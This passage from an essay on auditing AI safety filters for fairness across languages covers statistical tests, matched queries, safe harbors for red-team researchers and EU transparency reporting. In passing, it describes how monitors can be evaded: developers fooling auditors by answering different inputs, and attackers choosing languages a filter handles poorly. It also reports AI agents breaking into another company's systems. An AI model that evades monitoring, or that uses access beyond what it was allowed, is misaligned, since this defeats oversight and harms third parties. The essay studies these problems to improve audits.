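A filter that treats all languages equally will still seem to favor some of them in an audit. Suppose it wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless prompts in each of ten languages, and an auditor tests 100 harmless prompts in each. By chance, one language might get 6 wrongful flags and another 15. In simulations of this case by Sabadin and colleagues, the gap between the highest and lowest rates of wrongful flags averaged 9.2 percentage points.

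A standard approximation gives the same result:

expected gap ≈ d × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the true error rate, n is the number of prompts per language, and d depends on the number of languages. The value of d is about 1.13 for two languages, 2.33 for five, 3.08 for ten and 3.73 for twenty. With 100 prompts per language, the square root is 0.03, so the expected gap across ten languages is about 3.08 × 0.03 = 0.092, or 9.2 percentage points. With 1,000 prompts it falls to about 2.9 points, so ten times as many prompts remove only about two-thirds of the gap. The expected gap also grows with the number of languages, so a developer that tests twenty will tend to look less fair than an equally fair one that tests five.

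Statisticians often show the uncertainty in a figure with a bootstrap interval. They draw new samples at random from the test results, recalculate the figure each time and report the range that contains the middle 95 percent. This method works badly for the gap between the best and worst rates. The highest rate minus the lowest can't be negative, so the interval is never centered on zero, even when the true gap is zero. Each new sample also adds more noise to rates that noise has already spread apart. In the simulations, the interval never included a true gap of zero, and it included a true gap of 10 points only 64 to 76 percent of the time, instead of the intended 95 percent.

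Sabadin and colleagues recommend shuffling the results instead. The auditor pools the results from every language and reassigns them at random, giving each language as many cases as it had before. The average gap across thousands of shuffles is the gap to expect from chance. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one, and a small p-value means chance is a poor explanation for the real gap.

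They would publish this next to the observed gap, along with each language's error rate, number of cases and Wilson interval, a margin of error that stays reliable even for rates near zero. For 10 wrongful flags in 100 prompts, the Wilson interval runs from 5.5 to 17.4 percent. They would also report the rate for the worst-served language separately, since the audit is supposed to protect its speakers.

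Test cases generated from the same sentence template tend to succeed or fail together, so an auditor should shuffle whole templates rather than individual cases. The researchers had only about 20 templates per language for veiled hate, which made the gap expected from chance about 1.7 times larger than it would have been with independent cases.

This method changes how one should read their own results for guard models.

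| Guard model | Gap in harmless cases flagged | Expected from chance | Gap in hate missed | Expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Qwen3Guard | 11.2 points | 11.6 | 68.6 points | 23.5 |
| PolyGuard | 12.3 points | 12.6 | 39.3 points | 12.7 |

Both models protected speakers of some languages much less than speakers of others, and chance doesn't explain the gap. But the differences in wrongful flags were no larger than chance would produce. PolyGuard flagged more harmless cases in Arabic than in any other language, but that may have been chance.

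An audit also needs enough cases to find the differences that matter. If the normal error rate is 10 percent, about 200 cases per language give an 80 percent chance of detecting a language whose error rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 cases per language. Testing ten languages for both kinds of error would then take 16,000 cases, which native speakers would have to write or check. A large developer could easily afford this, but a university team might not be able to.

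Publishing only false positives would take less work but can be badly misleading. The word list and all three guard models that Sabadin and colleagues tested flagged the fewest harmless cases in Hindi, the language they handled worst. Hindi speakers would therefore appear to be treated best if only false positives were published. A developer could even improve its published figures by switching off its filter in the languages where it works worst.

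### Allowing for what people ask

Refusal rates can also differ between groups because the prompts about them differ. Suppose a model refuses 10 percent of harmless prompts and 90 percent of harmful ones, whichever group the prompt mentions. If 80 percent of the test prompts about group A are harmful, but 20 percent of those about group B are, the model refuses 74 percent of the prompts about A and 26 percent of those about B. The 48-point difference comes entirely from the choice of prompts.

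Hasan and Biswas correct for this in their audit of 21 open models by giving every group the same mix:

adjusted refusal rate = (refusal rate on the group's harmless prompts × share of harmless prompts in the whole test) + (refusal rate on its harmful prompts × share of harmful prompts in the whole test)

If half of the whole test is harmful, both groups in the example get an adjusted rate of 50 percent. In the real audit, the correction was small, reaching 1.16 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 for Teuken, a European model.

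Some figures, such as bans per 1,000 accounts, mix justified and unjustified decisions. A country with many penetration testers may have a high ban rate because its users write more attack code, so the auditor should compare its testers with testers elsewhere. This comparison wouldn't excuse the bans on testers, but it would show whether the problem is tied to occupation or nationality. The adjustment is less useful when the auditor reports false positives and misses separately, because doing so already deals with most of the problem.

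An auditor can adjust for too much. If a filter wrongly flags Hindi speakers and the auditor compares only users with the same number of earlier flags, the unfairness will disappear from the results. The auditor shouldn't adjust for anything the monitoring itself produced.

### Matched queries and company records

Outsiders can test filters without a developer's help by sending pairs of requests that differ in one respect. Khorramrouz and Levy did this by changing only the group named in a hateful request. Suppose an auditor sends 400 harmless requests in both Hindi and English. The filter blocks 30 only in Hindi and 10 only in English, and treats the other 360 pairs alike. The block rate is therefore 5 percentage points higher in Hindi, or (30 − 10) / 400. If language made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 400 such tests.

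Cases matched by translation don't read the way people write, so Sabadin and colleagues want native speakers to write or check them. An auditor could ask speakers of each language to write a request with the same purpose, such as learning how to store pesticide, in their own words. The pairs would then match less exactly but be more realistic.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what an auditor gains from more queries, more processing power or a look inside the model. They trained 1,650 small classifiers that favored one of two groups to different degrees, then trained another network to estimate the gap between groups in each one from 4 to 100 queries. When that network was reasonably large, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while seeing inside the classifier cut it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes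 sense because the gap is a difference in the classifier's outputs, which an outsider can see.

Outsiders do much worse if the developer cheats. In a second experiment, a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different input. Auditors who saw only the final answers could only guess which were false, however many queries they made. They improved as they saw more of the model's internal calculations. The classifiers had only five inputs each, so the numbers may not apply to a commercial filter, but the difficulty probably does. A provider that recognized an auditor's account could relax its filter for that account, and the audit would find nothing wrong.

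Other parts of the audit depend on records that only the company has.

| Question | What outsiders can do | Records that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the filter block more harmless prompts in Hindi than in English? | send matched queries | none |
| Do wrongful flags lead to more bans for Hindi speakers? | risk their own accounts | flags and bans by language |
| Do small firms get fewer exemptions? | read the published conditions | applications and decisions by size of customer |
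| How much use is exempt? | very little | requests from exempt customers |
| How long do wrongly banned people wait? | collect complaints | dates of bans, appeals and returns |

Even a developer that lets auditors in may limit what they see. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, three researchers from METR had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, couldn't query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report.

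An audit of who bears the burden of monitoring can use much less sensitive material. It needs counts of bans and appeals, which nobody could use to copy a model. The counts might reveal how many customers a company has in each country, but the company could give the full numbers to the auditor and publish only rates and margins of error.

Miss rates by language are harder to publish safely, because attackers could use them to choose which language to write in. A company could reasonably fix the worst weaknesses before publishing. It shouldn't withhold the figures for long, because attackers can find a language the monitor handles poorly by trying several, while that language's speakers may not know they have less protection.

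### When the tester loses the account

Testing a filter on harmful prompts looks like misuse. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports cases of researchers losing accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Each suspension cost him money, and the company made it hard to open new accounts by blocking credit cards and email addresses.

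Honest security work still carries this risk. *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that on October 23, 2026, OpenAI closed the account of a researcher known as @log4j for "cyber abuse". He had been using its tools to study the software of his own Samsung television, and he also lost about $500 in credit. Eleven days later, OpenAI apologized for its mistake and restored the account. By then the case had caused a public argument, and an OpenAI researcher had said that the company never meant to ban reverse engineering. A user whose case drew less attention might have waited longer. *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* (Puri, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code had also restricted some work of this kind.

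Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would make every reasonable effort not to penalize their accounts, and would restore any it closed by mistake. A company could not refuse research because the results might embarrass it, and could not be the sole judge of who had acted in good faith.

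The technical promise could work in two ways. A university or other trusted body could approve researchers in advance and give them access through its own API keys, taking responsibility for any misuse. Or researchers could start without permission and rely on a transparent appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer. Advance approval would help researchers without contacts at the company, since Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI's employees made it easier to get into its programs. But advance approval would fail if companies chose only a few friendly partners.

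If researchers are protected, attackers may claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection depends on conduct, which a company or court can judge afterward. This works well for lawsuits but less well for bans, because a provider watching a possible attack has to act before it knows who is behind it. Approving researchers in advance solves this, but the provider then knows which accounts to treat gently. An auditor could instead leave a sealed list of test accounts with a third party, who would open it only if the provider banned one of them.

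OpenAI adopted part of the plan after seeing a draft, extending its legal protection to research on model safety. In June 2024, three of the plan's proponents, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, took it to American policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, which pointed out that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but had not done the same for research on AI safety. In March 2025, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* found that independent testers still lacked legal protection and that many didn't report the flaws they found. It offered a standard report form, legal wording for developers to adopt, and a design for a central body that would pass reports to every affected company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues also recommended safe harbors for auditors who follow good practice.

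That same month HackerOne (2026), which runs programs that reward people for finding software flaws, introduced a voluntary safe harbor. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to waive some of their terms of service, and to support researchers if others sue them over authorized work. The safe harbor covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. HackerOne's announcement doesn't mention suspended accounts or appeals, so it leaves out much of the technical safe harbor.

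The largest developers have kept more control. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes how OpenAI selects the members of its own testing network and decides which of them to use, some for as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic asks people who find a vulnerability to coordinate with it before publishing. Both arrangements suit someone looking for a single serious flaw much better than they suit an auditor with 16,000 test prompts, particularly one who might find that the company treats Hindi speakers unfairly.

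### The Digital Services Act as a working model

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms to do part of this audit by reporting accuracy figures for each official EU language. A 2024 regulation made the requirement more exact by requiring "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content", as quoted in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), and an explanation of how the platform calculated them. Platforms had to publish their first reports in a common format by the end of February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). The largest platforms must report twice a year and other services once a year.

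Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Recall is the share of harmful items that the system catches, or 1 minus the miss rate. A filter that flags 15 of 20 harmful messages and 49 of 980 harmless ones has 75 percent recall, 23.4 percent precision and 94.6 percent accuracy, which is the share of all decisions that are right. A filter that never flagged anything would be 98 percent accurate on the same messages, so accuracy is a poor measure when harm is rare. Accuracy can also differ between two languages just because one has a larger share of harmful messages.

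The list doesn't include the false-positive rate, but readers can work it out if all three figures come from one representative sample. They first find π, the share of messages that are harmful:

π = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × recall + recall / precision)

false-positive rate = π × recall × (1 / precision − 1) / (1 − π)

For this filter, π is 2 percent and the false-positive rate is 5 percent. The phrase "automatically removed content" could be a problem, because a platform that checks only what it removed can calculate precision but can't know what it missed, so its recall figure would be meaningless. Readers can notice this from the explanation of the method.

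Reporting by language has already exposed some large differences in the number of moderators. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) describes the first round of reporting, by 19 platforms. X disclosed that it had more than 2,000 moderators whose main language was English, but no more than two each for Dutch, Polish, Italian and several other languages. Some difference is to be expected because X has far more posts in English, but two people can't review much of what is posted in Dutch.

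The act also shows how optional reporting can leave gaps. Platforms send a record of each moderation decision to a public database, which has an optional field for the language of the content. *Automated Transparency* (2024) found that field filled in for about half the records it examined, but only three very large services used it: Google Shopping, Google Play and Booking.com. A researcher could not have used the field to compare removals of Polish and French posts on a social network.

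On appeals, the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) counts almost 50 million decisions that platforms reversed in two years. Users can also take a dispute to an outside body. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the disputes they resolved. People who go that far probably have unusually strong cases, so the 52 percent rate doesn't mean that half of all moderation is wrong. By comparison, Anthropic, reviewing its own decisions, reversed 11 bans per 100 appeals in the first half of 2026. An outside body that reviewed bans of AI accounts would help show whether that figure is low because the bans were sound.

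A version for AI developers would need to cover more products and languages. OpenAI's European report omits the API, where business customers negotiate their exemptions, and the EU's official languages don't include Arabic or Hindi. It would be better to require figures for every language with more than a certain number of users, along with figures on bans, waiting times and the share of use that is exempt.

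### Comparing groups without asking who everyone is

Auditors who compare groups need to know who belongs to each one. People may not want an AI company to record their ethnicity, religion or health, and a list made for the audit could do great harm if a government demanded it or a thief stole it. A Uyghur user, for instance, might reasonably prefer a slightly unfair filter to having their ethnicity recorded in a database.

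Much of the audit needs no user data. Sabadin and colleagues compared eleven languages using published test cases. The same approach works for prompts that mention a religion or a disability, because the auditor knows what each prompt contains. These tests can show whether the filter is likely to cause uneven scrutiny, though not who loses an account.

Some comparisons can use data the company already holds, such as subscription type, billing country and the language of prompts. Anthropic could test the complaints of Russian emigrants by counting identity checks and bans for each country that issued the identity documents. Its contractor already has the passports, so Anthropic would need only the totals, and it could leave out any country with too few cases to keep individuals anonymous.

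Guessing which group each user belongs to is a poor substitute for knowing it. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 15 percent of harmless messages from one group and 5 percent from another of equal size, and software guesses each user's group correctly 80 percent of the time. The wrong guesses mix the groups together, so the auditor would see rates of 13 and 7 percent, and a true gap of 10 points would look like 6. Software that infers ethnicity from names or dialect may also make more mistakes about some groups than others, and it creates a sensitive record about people without their consent.

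The safest way to check whether scrutiny varies with users' ethnicity or disability is probably a voluntary survey run by someone other than the developer. A research institute could ask users about themselves and get their permission to look up whether the developer had flagged or banned them. The developer would send the outcomes without seeing the survey answers, and the institute would publish only rates for large groups. The institute would have to invite banned users too. Users with the most to fear might not reply, and test prompts may be the only acceptable evidence for them.
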